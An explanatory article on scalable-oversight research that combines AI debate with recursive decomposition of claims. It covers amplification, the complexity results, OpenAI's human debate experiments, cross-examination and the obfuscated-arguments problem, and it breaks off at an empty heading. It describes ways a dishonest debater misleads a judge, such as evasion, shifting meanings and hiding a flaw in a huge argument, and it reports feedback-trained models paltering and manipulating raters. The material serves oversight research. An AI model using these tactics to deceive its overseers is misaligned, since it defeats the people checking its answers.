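# Debate with recursive decomposition of claims

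## What are decomposition and debate, and why combine them?

Decomposition and debate are two proposed methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check for themselves. In decomposition, also called factored cognition, someone splits a hard question into subquestions and combines their answers into an answer to the original. In debate, two AIs argue about an answer and a person with limited time or knowledge decides who won. Researchers at OpenAI set out both ideas in 2018, and much of the theoretical work since then has been an attempt to combine them. In the combined approach, the AIs argue down a tree of smaller and smaller claims, and the person judges one small claim at the bottom. This is still a research programme, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using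 such a protocol in production.

### The supervision problem

Training an AI system requires a signal that separates better behaviour from worse. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can calculate the score. For labelling images or driving, a person can demonstrate the task or rate the result. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a huge computer network, which nobody can do alone or understand well enough to rate an AI that does it. The signal could instead come from waiting to see the outcome, but for a new transit system each data point might take ten years.

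So trainers tend to reward something easier to measure, such as whether users say they are satisfied. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained this way might learn to keep up appearances or to manipulate the people rating it. A milder version of this has since appeared in experiments. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction score after it was trained on human feedback. On one of the benchmarks, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

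Some AI outputs are too long for people to check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. An expert could judge any single passage, but even a misplaced comma can matter (some have cost companies and governments millions), and reading a whole contract to produce one training label is far too expensive. In other cases, the reader can't see how the work was done. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) imagines an AI agent that carries out a social science project. The agent computes hundreds of subgroup statistics and writes up the most surprising one, which nobody told it not to do, and a reader of the finished paper might have no way to tell. The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is that people must reward correct answers that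 they can't tell from incorrect ones without help.

### Decomposition

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers questions with help from copies of the model being trained. Given a question, the person writes a subquestion that would help answer it, and a copy of the current model answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person answers the original question, and the model is trained to produce that answer directly.

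At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help from it, and the model learns to answer only questions a person could answer alone. Once it can answer those, the person can give it simple parts of slightly harder questions, and the answers to the harder questions become the next training targets. To save human labour, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data.

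A person choosing between two designs for a transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into further questions about likely ridership, delays, and how well each design serves particular neighbourhoods. Someone still has to decide how much a shorter commute is worth in money. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn such value judgements from how people combine the answers.

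The training procedure is based on an ideal that Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained to Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP. In this ideal, a person can put subquestions to copies of themselves, who can put further subquestions to more copies, and so on. It is usually called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". If the person is asked where to go on holiday, one copy looks up the price of flights, another the climate, and another the travel restrictions. The case for trusting the result is that every node in the tree is a person trying to give a good answer. Amplification trains a model to imitate this tree one layer at a time.

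The subquestions have to stand on their own for this to work. *Factored Cognition*, a short guide from Ought, a research non-profit that worked on the idea, describes "many small and mostly independent tasks". Whoever looks up the flights, for example, should not need to know why anyone asked.

Claims can be broken down in the same way as questions. A claim tree has a main claim at the top, the subclaims that support it underneath, their own subclaims below those, and so on down to leaves that a person can judge directly. Its width, q, is the number of subclaims at each split, and its depth, d, is the number of levels of splitting. At every split, an agreed rule called the aggregator turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the parent claim. If the aggregator is AND, the parent is true only when all its subclaims are true, while under majority vote it is true when more than half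 of them are.

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions from the expert, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. But the human's part was played by a hand-written program that already knew how to split each puzzle. The experiment is therefore evidence that the training loop works, but it leaves open whether people can split a real policy question, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Errors also built up across levels. The program working with copies of the model was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was one level below, because each good answer required several good subanswers.

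### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with the idea of debate while trying to understand amplification better, and described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Below, Alice is the debater who gives an answer and defends it, and Bob is the one who disputes it.

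On the holiday question, Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known about the passport problem or the expedited service. The judge also did not have to hear about Hawaii, the beaches, or Alaskan summers. The full reason for preferring one destination is a tree of all the points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one path through it.

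One path can tell the judge something about the rest if the debaters are skilled. Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but one game between two strong players is decent evidence about the opening, and even a novice can see who won. A game between two beginners would show very little. Similarly, Barnes pointed out that a debate transcript supports the winner's answer only if the loser raised the objections that mattered. This is why training matters. Over many debates, Bob should get better at finding flaws and Alice should learn that flawed answers lose. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

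A later paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which a dispute narrows to one fact that a person can check. One AI, Alice, writes a large change to a software project, and another, Bob, reviews it. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice responds by tracing the function step by step on that input. Bob disputes one step, a call to a software library, and says that the library behaves differently. Alice cites the documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs another version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the change.

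### The two side by side

The software example already combines decomposition, which supplies the tree, with debate, in which an opponent decides where in the tree to look. The table compares amplification with this kind of debate.

| | Iterated amplification | Debate down a claim tree |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the claim? | The person, later with help from copies of the model | Alice |
| Who chooses the branch to follow? | Nobody: every subquestion gets an answer | Bob |
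| How much of the tree does someone check? | All of it in the ideal; in training, one split at a time, with copies answering for everything below | One path, ending in one leaf |
| What catches an error? | The person, if the subanswers fail to fit together | Bob, who wins by exposing it, and then the judge at the leaf |

Christiano and colleagues see the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate as who answers the subquestions. In amplification, each subquestion goes to an independent copy with no stake in the main answer, while in debate it goes to a debater who has a position to defend. A copy that looks up flights has no reason to misstate the price in favour of Bali. But it also has no reason to look for others' mistakes, and no one else in amplification is assigned to do so.

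Debate also requires less of the person. In basic amplification the human must think of the right subquestions, whereas in debate AIs do this, and they may be much better at it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who can compare any two holiday destinations and must find the best of a thousand. Splitting the problem into pairwise comparisons gives something like a knockout tournament, about ten rounds deep. A debate needs two moves. Alice names the destination she claims is best, and Bob names a better one if there is one. They add that amplification could gain the same advantage if trainers made the question-asking model compete against the answering model, so the two methods were closer from the outset than a table suggests.

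Decomposition and debate each address a weakness in the other. An open-ended debate stops when neither side thinks it can change the judge's mind, but the judge may have been convinced for bad reasons. Irving and colleagues worry in particular that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Decomposing the main claim into a tree of smaller claims narrows the dispute to something small enough to check. This produces far more small claims than anyone can check, but an opponent with a motive to find the flawed one could make most of that checking unnecessary.

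Combining decomposition and debate does not help when a claim cannot be broken into a tree of subclaims. Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked across all its training data. Nobody can verify that claim in a debate without going back through the data, and splitting it into subquestions would have the same problem.

### A tree with 1,024 leaves

Suppose Alice claims that a software change is safe to release. She supports the claim with four subclaims, supports each of those with four more, and so on for five levels. The levels hold 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 claims. In general, a full tree of width q and depth d has q^d leaves, and Li and colleagues say a brute-force check would take q^d human judgements.

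Suppose the aggregator is AND at every split, and exactly one of the 1,024 leaves is false. That leaf makes every claim above it false, including the main claim. A person who relies on decomposition alone has to check every leaf, since any unchecked leaf might be the false one. At five minutes each, that takes about 85 hours. Amplification avoids this work by having trained copies answer for the lower levels, so the person at the top reads only four subanswers. The person must then trust that the copies learned what a full check would have found.

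In a debate, Alice states her four subclaims and says they are all true. One is false, and Bob points to it. She defends it with four more, and Bob points again. After five choices, they reach a single leaf. The judge spends five minutes on it and finds it false, so Bob wins. Alice has written 20 subclaims, four at each of five levels, and the judge has checked one.

The saving comes entirely from Bob's choices. If he knows which of the four subclaims is false at each level, he reaches the bad leaf in five choices. If he picks at random, he has a one in four chance at each level and reaches it in one of 1,024 debates on average. The judge spends five minutes either way, but when Bob guesses, that time is almost always wasted.

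### The vocabulary of the proofs

Whether Bob can choose well and how much work it takes him are questions about computation, so the theory of debate uses terms from computational complexity theory.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Alphabetising a shelf of books can be done in polynomial time, but trying every possible order of guests along a table cannot, because ten guests have about 3.6 million orders and twenty have more than two quintillion. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough approximation of how much computation a judge can do.

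NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. A large sudoku may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. For supervision, NP corresponds to answers that a person could not have found but can recognise as correct once an AI presents them.

*PSPACE* is the larger class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. No single sequence of moves would prove it, because a winning plan needs a reply to every move the opponent might make. Irving and colleagues proved that optimal debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas judging a lone AI's answers reaches only NP. They offer this as an analogy and do not expect trained systems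 to solve all such problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a proof that the honest debater has a winning strategy does not show that training will find it. This caution applies to most of the theory.

The proofs model the human judge as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers one small question per query without revealing how it reached the answer. Similarly, a native speaker can tell you whether a sentence sounds right, but usually can't give you the rule. In the 2023 model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters use their own knowledge to predict what a person would say, so only the judge's queries take human time. A good protocol therefore keeps the number of judge queries small.

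A debate protocol is *complete* if an honest Alice with a correct answer wins whatever Bob does, and *sound* if Alice does not profit from a wrong answer when Bob plays well. Under the 2023 definition, which allows for chance, honest Alice must win with probability at least c when her answer is right, and with probability at most s when it is wrong, whatever her strategy. Here c is greater than one half and s is less, so repeating the debate and taking the majority result can make mistakes as rare as one likes.

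Soundness depends on Bob playing well, which he can do in the PSPACE proof because both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so Alice may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, a false argument that both debaters know is flawed although neither can locate the flaw. Bob must then guess among the branches again. It is unclear whether a debate that moves down a claim tree removes the difference between decomposition and debate, or moves the difficulty from checking 1,024 leaves to knowing which one to check.

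## How does a debate work its way down a tree of claims?

Researchers call a debate that moves down a claim tree a recursive debate. Irving and colleagues described a formal version in 2018 and used it to show how hard a question a judge with little computing power could settle. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano then led an attempt at OpenAI to make recursive debate work in ordinary language, where a debater can dodge questions, imply things without saying them, and change what their words mean.

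### From one statement to PSPACE

The 2018 result replaces the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Without debaters, H has to answer a question q by itself, so it can settle only questions that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If Alice may make one statement, x, the answer is yes when there is some x for which H(q, x) = 1. This gives NP, because Alice finds the evidence and H only checks it. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice needs an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y he chooses. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀):

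∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

A textbook theorem shows that every question in PSPACE can be rewritten in this form, with a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question's length. So for any such question, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play produces the right answer. Complexity theorists had studied similar contests under other names since 1981, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate.

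### Halving a computation

The proof is short but gives little idea of how a debate would go. Irving and colleagues also described a protocol for checking a long computation, which shows how debate reduces the judge's work.

Suppose a computation applies the 1,024 transactions in a ledger one step at a time, and its state after each step is the current balance. Alice announces the closing balance, and Bob says it is wrong. To narrow the dispute, Alice states the balance after 512 transactions. If the closing balance is wrong, either the midpoint balance does not follow from the opening balance, or the closing balance does not follow from the midpoint balance. Bob says which half he disputes, Alice states the balance at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process.

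Suppose Alice has recorded transaction 700 as £10 more than it was. Her balances are correct through transaction 699 and £10 too high from transaction 700 on.

| Round | Alice gives the balance after transaction | Her figure is | Bob disputes transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | right | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | wrong | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | right | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | wrong | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | right | 673–704 |
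| 6 | 688 | right | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | right | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | wrong | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | right | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | right | 700 |

Ten rounds are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge applies transaction 700 to Alice's balance after transaction 699, gets a different figure from hers, and rules for Bob. As a claim tree, this debate has a width of 2, a depth of 10, and AND as its aggregator, and the judge has checked one of its 1,024 leaves.

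Bob's rule is to dispute the second half if Alice's midpoint is right and the first half if it is wrong. If her final balance is wrong, the stretch in dispute therefore always starts from a right balance and ends at a wrong one, and when only one step remains, that step must contain an error. Alice gains nothing by inventing a different midpoint, since Bob's rule covers right and wrong midpoints alike. If she is honest, every step Bob could lead the judge to will pass the judge's check. The protocol is therefore complete and, provided Bob can follow his rule, sound.

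Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so a debate about 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take 100 rounds. This is how debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. A computer with m bits of memory has about 2ᵐ possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state it will repeat forever. So any computation that finishes does so within about 2ᵐ steps, which about m rounds of halving can cover. Each state is only m bits long, so Alice can write it out for the judge.

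### What the halving protocol assumes

To follow his rule, Bob must always know which half is wrong. For a ledger, he can add up the transactions himself. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, he would need to know the state halfway through, and no one could build a computer that runs enough steps to reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised this objection in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, noting that the honest side has to simulate an exponential number of steps. Halving saves the judge almost all the work, but the debaters must still know the result of the whole computation and of every part they might have to discuss.

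The judge sees no proof that Alice's balance after transaction 699 is right, and accepts it because Bob had the chance to dispute it and did not. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay in an online discussion among alignment researchers, questions whether a human judge should accept claims about huge computations until someone disproves them. It argues that if the judge instead assesses each claim on its merits, debate can only solve problems in NP. That seems right as a reading of the theorem. Debate gets beyond NP because the judge treats Bob's silence as evidence that a claim is true, and this evidence is weak if Bob could not have found the error.

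Halving also fails when the computation involves chance. Suppose the question is how 1,024 tosses of a fair coin are likely to turn out, and Alice says that all of them will be heads. That sequence is almost impossible, but each toss could well come up heads, so Bob can't lead the judge to an implausible step. Irving and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if the question specifies the random numbers in advance, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, and they left the problem open.

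### Rules for debates in ordinary language

In the second half of 2019, the OpenAI team had people debate puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who knew less physics. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. *Writeup*, the 2020 account of the project by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that free-form debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team changed the rules repeatedly, each time in response to a way the dishonest debater had found to win or stall. In the examples below, Alice is dishonest and Bob is honest.

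Alice's simplest tactic was evasion. In a debate about an iceberg, Bob asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. Alice asked what he meant and added a question of her own. A judge who doesn't understand the physics can't easily tell whether she is confused or stalling.

The team therefore replaced free text with rounds. In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims and then object to parts of each other's argument. When Bob objects to one of Alice's claims, she can concede, in which case the objection becomes part of her argument, or she can challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, so Alice can no longer change the subject, though she can still be vague. The debate continues until it reaches a depth limit or no challenged objections are left. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole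 debate.

Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, because the team had noticed that whoever set the terms of the discussion had an advantage. Alice could break a problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were each true within that framework. Bob did worse when he could only attack her framework than when he could also present his own.

Even so, Alice could win with a bad argument whose claims are all true. Suppose she argues that a software change is safe to release because it passes every test and is smaller than the last ten changes. Both claims are true, but no test covers the part of the program that she changed. Bob has to dispute one of the claims, and he would lose on either. The revised rules, which Barnes and Christiano describe in the December 2020 post *Debate update*, address this by adding a question to every round: "given the questions and answers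 provided in this round, which answer is better?" Bob can choose to debate this question and argue that the tests do not support Alice's conclusion. He can therefore challenge how Alice's subclaims combine, whereas the aggregator in the ledger could not be disputed.

Another difficulty was that claims in ordinary language are often neither clearly true nor clearly false. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald", when France has no king. Under the revised rules, the judge compares two answers to the same question and does not have to call either one true. If Alice says the king is bald and Bob says there is no king, Bob's answer is better. The debaters support their answers with subquestions and subanswers, and each can propose a different answer to the other's subquestions.

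Someone must also choose which disagreement to follow. Under the 2019 rules, the dishonest debater chose, as a deliberately harsh test. If a random debater chooses each time instead, Alice can return to the same question whenever she is picked, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle, which is a good result for her. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because debates that always end in a draw are no use for training.

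The solution was to have each debater say, at the end of a round, whether they will give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate goes next. If both will, one is picked at random, and if neither will, the debate ends. Suppose that each choice takes 1 point and a win is worth 20. If Bob needs ten choices to reach the error in Alice's argument, he gives up 10 points and wins 20. Alice can give up points to choose too, but if Bob's argument has no error for her to reach, she never earns them back. The number of points per choice has to suit the depth of the tree, since at 3 points Bob would give up 30 to win 20. Bob also has to know which claims lead to the error, because he loses points for wrong turns as well.

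The last problem was how to handle probabilities. Irving and colleagues had already suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. But suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98%, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the truth wins, Alice will win 98% of the time, and training will teach both of them to exaggerate.

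Barnes and Christiano instead score the debaters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With a logarithmic score, Alice scores about 0.02 higher than Bob when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false. On average she scores about 0.09 lower per claim, so exaggerating no longer helps her. The debaters must also train to maximise their expected score rather than their chance of winning.

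Scoring each claim separately causes a further problem when claims depend on each other. Suppose Alice's argument needs both A and B to be true, and Bob knows that exactly one of them is false but not which. If he gives each a probability of 50%, this seems to imply a 25% chance that both are true. Under the revised rules, he gives his probability for B assuming that A is true. He can then say 50% for A and 0% for B, which correctly implies a 0% chance that both are true.

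### Cross-examination

Once debaters could narrow a dispute to a few short claims, Alice had a new way to cheat. Claims are often ambiguous out of context, so she could wait to see which part of her argument Bob attacked before deciding what she had meant.

One of the physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it. Alice argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. Neither meaning makes both steps true. When Bob attacks one step, Alice adopts the meaning that saves it, and the judge, who sees only that step, notices nothing wrong. Bob could try to explain the switch, but arguments were limited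 to 250 characters, and he might also have to rule out several other meanings of "displacement".

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can list everything an opponent might ask. The solution grew out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to what came later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this as a debater erasing their opponent's memory of the debate and asking them to commit to an answer.

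Bob can therefore ask a copy of Alice whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. He can also ask several copies, perhaps ten, the same question and choose which answer to quote. If their answers differ, he shows the judge the contradiction. These exchanges take place outside the main debate, so they take the judge's time only when Bob quotes one.

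In the team's example, Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the numbers up to 10, where she claims there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". She has counted 5 twice. Bob asks a copy what "between" means, and it says greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so Bob disputes the second count and wins. If the copy had included 5, he would have pointed out that the two ranges overlap.

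Human debaters can't save copies of themselves, so the team designed substitutes for the copies. In one version, which they had not tested, each debater has a partner outside the room who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and then says what it meant.

Alice does best if Bob cannot predict her answers, but her copies must still agree with one another. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and no team can agree on a move in secret. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, which might make training unstable.

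Some later protocols are also called cross-examination, though they don't question saved copies. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), Bob challenges one of Alice's stated probabilities.

### Why cross-examination reaches NEXP

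The same ambiguity as in the iceberg example can arise in the halving protocol. Alice could write down each midpoint of the ledger because a balance is a single number. Suppose the state is instead a spreadsheet with more cells than the judge could read, and each step updates one cell using a few others. Alice can then describe the midpoint only partially, and a vast number of different spreadsheets may fit her description. One of them might follow correctly from the start and another might lead correctly to the end, even if none does both. After a couple of rounds, every state under discussion is ambiguous in this way, and Bob can't show that either half is wrong.

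With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate what cell 40,000 contains after step 512. The copy doesn't know which half he has disputed, so it can't adjust its answer. If Alice's copies answer all such questions consistently, she has in effect committed herself to the contents of every cell after every step, even though nobody has written them down. Bob can then halve this implied record as he halved the ledger, until he reaches a step that breaks the rules of the computation. The step involves only a few cells, which the judge can read. If Alice changes one of their values to hide the error, Bob questions more copies until one contradicts her.

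Alice's implied record can be exponentially long, and so can each state in it. NEXP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. It is the same as NP with "exponential" in place of "polynomial", so the evidence may be exponentially long. As in NP, Alice may have guessed part of the evidence, so long as she sticks to her guess. Barnes and colleagues concluded that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. For supervision, this would mean that a judge could rely on an argument far too long for anyone to write out, with intermediate stages far too large for anyone to read, if a person could follow each small step.

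Bob's task is even harder in the extension than in halving. He must find the faulty step in an exponentially large record, which requires predicting what Alice's copies would say about any part of it. Barnes and colleagues justify assuming he can do this by making the debaters two copies of one model. They also suggest letting the debaters share their internal activations, so that Bob has access to whatever Alice is computing.

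### What comes from decomposition and what from debate

Decomposition supplies the subquestions, the subanswers and the rule that the judge looks at one small piece at a time. It also supplies the extra question of whether the subanswers support the main answer, which a person in amplification faces whenever they combine subanswers. The objections, the choice of which one to follow, the payments and the competitive scoring come from debate, since they make sense only when two players want different outcomes.

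Cross-examination draws on both debate and amplification. Bob uses it against his opponent, but it works because the copy he questions has no context, like the independent copies that answer subquestions in amplification. This gives debate some of the same independence for the statements Bob asks about.

A reply to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that when debaters choose how to split the claims, they must be strong enough to find the whole tree, and people must still be able to recognise a good split and check a leaf.

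In theory, decomposition can answer nearly as wide a range of questions as debate. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post, ranked plain debate level with amplification in which the copies exchange only short messages, and debate with cross-examination above both. A follow-up then raised that form of amplification to EXP, the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. EXP is contained in NEXP, the class for debate with cross-examination. These results are for ideal versions of the methods.

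By August 2020, the OpenAI team was recruiting outsiders to try to break the protocol. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* calls the rules "somewhat complicated". They reward Bob for using what he knows about Alice's errors, but in the human debates Alice could often build a false argument whose error he couldn't find.

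## How can a false argument hide its error from both debaters?

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debating well might take more computing power than any real debater has. The human debates suggested the problem might also be common, because the false arguments needed only ordinary claims about physics.

### A false argument and its honest double

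An obfuscated argument has flaws that neither debater can locate. It can be invalid because of only a few flawed steps, and it is so large that a naive search is unlikely to find any of them. An honest Bob can therefore say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Judges cannot reject every argument of this kind, because some honest arguments look the same. In the table, Alice defends the argument and Bob disputes it.

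| | Obfuscated false argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| Flawed steps | A few, which are enough to make it invalid | None, though a few would be enough |
| Would a random search find a few flaws? | Almost never | Almost never, if there were any |
| What Bob says | There is a flaw, but he can't find it | There is a flaw, but he can't find it |
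| What the judge finds on checking one step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

The judge can't tell a sound argument from a false one with a hidden error only if honest Alice is also unable to convince the judge that Bob would have found a flaw if there were one. If she could, his failure to find one would count in her favour. She may be unable to because Bob could have missed a flaw, because she doesn't know whether he could have, or because she knows he would have found it only from long experience that she can't turn into an argument.

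Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would identify obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can share two of the candidates. The first is that the argument is not the reason the debater making it believes anything. An honest debater also often has to argue differently from how she reached her answer, because she used shortcuts that the judge has no reason to accept. The second is that the argument is long and a single error can invalidate it, which is also true of some honest arguments.

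### The factoring example

You can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not give its factors, 7 and 13. Computers can run such tests quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, but no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor numbers that size.

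RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that its creators made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge. Suppose Alice says that it is prime. She picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one claim is false, but he does not know which. If he could always tell, he could find the smaller factor in about 1,000 rounds by repeatedly halving the range, as in the ledger debate.

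Alice can also use more than two claims. If she divides the range into 1,000 intervals and claims for each one that it contains no prime factor, at least 998 of her claims are true, because RSA-2048 has only two prime factors.

Bob can counter with the result of the primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can reply that the proof must contain a mistake she can't find, which is what Bob says about her argument. Any step of Bob's proof that a judge checks will be correct, and so will almost any of Alice's claims. A judge would have to check a great many steps to tell the two arguments apart, and a judge with time for that would have little need for a debate, because the debaters could write everything out for a checker to read.

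Barnes and Christiano call the example "simplistic" and do not think it would make a real debate fail. Bob could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake as evidence that there is none, and conclude nothing from Bob's failure to name a factor. Judges could also learn to reject arguments like Alice's on sight. The proof is also short, and one reader asked why the judge couldn't check all of it. Barnes made a similar point to Filan. The problem is harder when the honest argument is long too, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

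The example also depends on factoring being hard, and AI systems made progress on it in 2026. In September, Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to factor a 270-digit number from the same set of challenges, and he published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). In November, Google DeepMind's agents made attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper, but *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. In December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption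 warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

The example still holds for RSA-2048. A fast way to factor numbers of that size would break the example, because Bob could then point to the false interval. The general problem would remain, since Alice only needs questions that neither debater can answer, and factoring is one source of them.

### One flaw among N leaves

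When Bob had to guess in the software example, he reached the one false leaf in 1 of 1,024 debates on average. In general, if one of N = q^d leaves is false, a random path reaches it with probability

(1/q)^d = 1/q^d = 1/N.

With 1,024 leaves, he would need 710 debates for an even chance of finding the flaw once.

An obfuscated argument spreads Bob's doubt evenly across its claims. At each split, the branches look about equally likely to contain the error, so each further level leaves less doubt about any one claim. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false and still have to agree that any given leaf is 99.9% likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano show with an example in formal logic that such an argument can have any number of levels, so Alice can make the chance of error at each leaf as small as she likes.

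Debaters give up points to choose a branch, a rule meant to reward a debater who knows where the error is. Here, the rule discourages Bob from looking. If each choice takes 1 point and a win earns 20, Bob loses 5 points by choosing branches down five levels and wins back about 0.02 on average. He does better not to choose, and if Alice doesn't choose either, the debate ends without anyone reaching the flaw.

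Mistakes by the judge make the signal even weaker. Suppose the judge gets one leaf in a hundred wrong. Honest Alice then loses 1.0% of her debates because of these mistakes, and dishonest Alice loses about 1.1% of hers. Detecting the difference reliably would take tens of thousands of debates, and training would have to detect it from wins and losses alone.

A random search is more likely to find an error if the conclusion can still hold when a few claims are false. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the leaves are false, then a random path through a failed argument reaches a false leaf at least one time in ten. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only when a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it takes many flaws to make the conclusion fail.

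*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by researchers who had worked on doubly-efficient debate, measures the same loss in running time. In its model, the debaters can answer some questions that a person can't, but each such answer expands into a longer series of steps that a person can judge. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing out the full solution would take a million steps. In a debate with two levels, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in total. With k levels of t steps each, she writes about k × t steps instead of t^k.

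The saving disappears if Alice can fill in answers that neither debater knows. If one of her 1,000 answers is wrong and Bob can't tell which, he needs all of them expanded, and the total is back to a million.

### The physics debates

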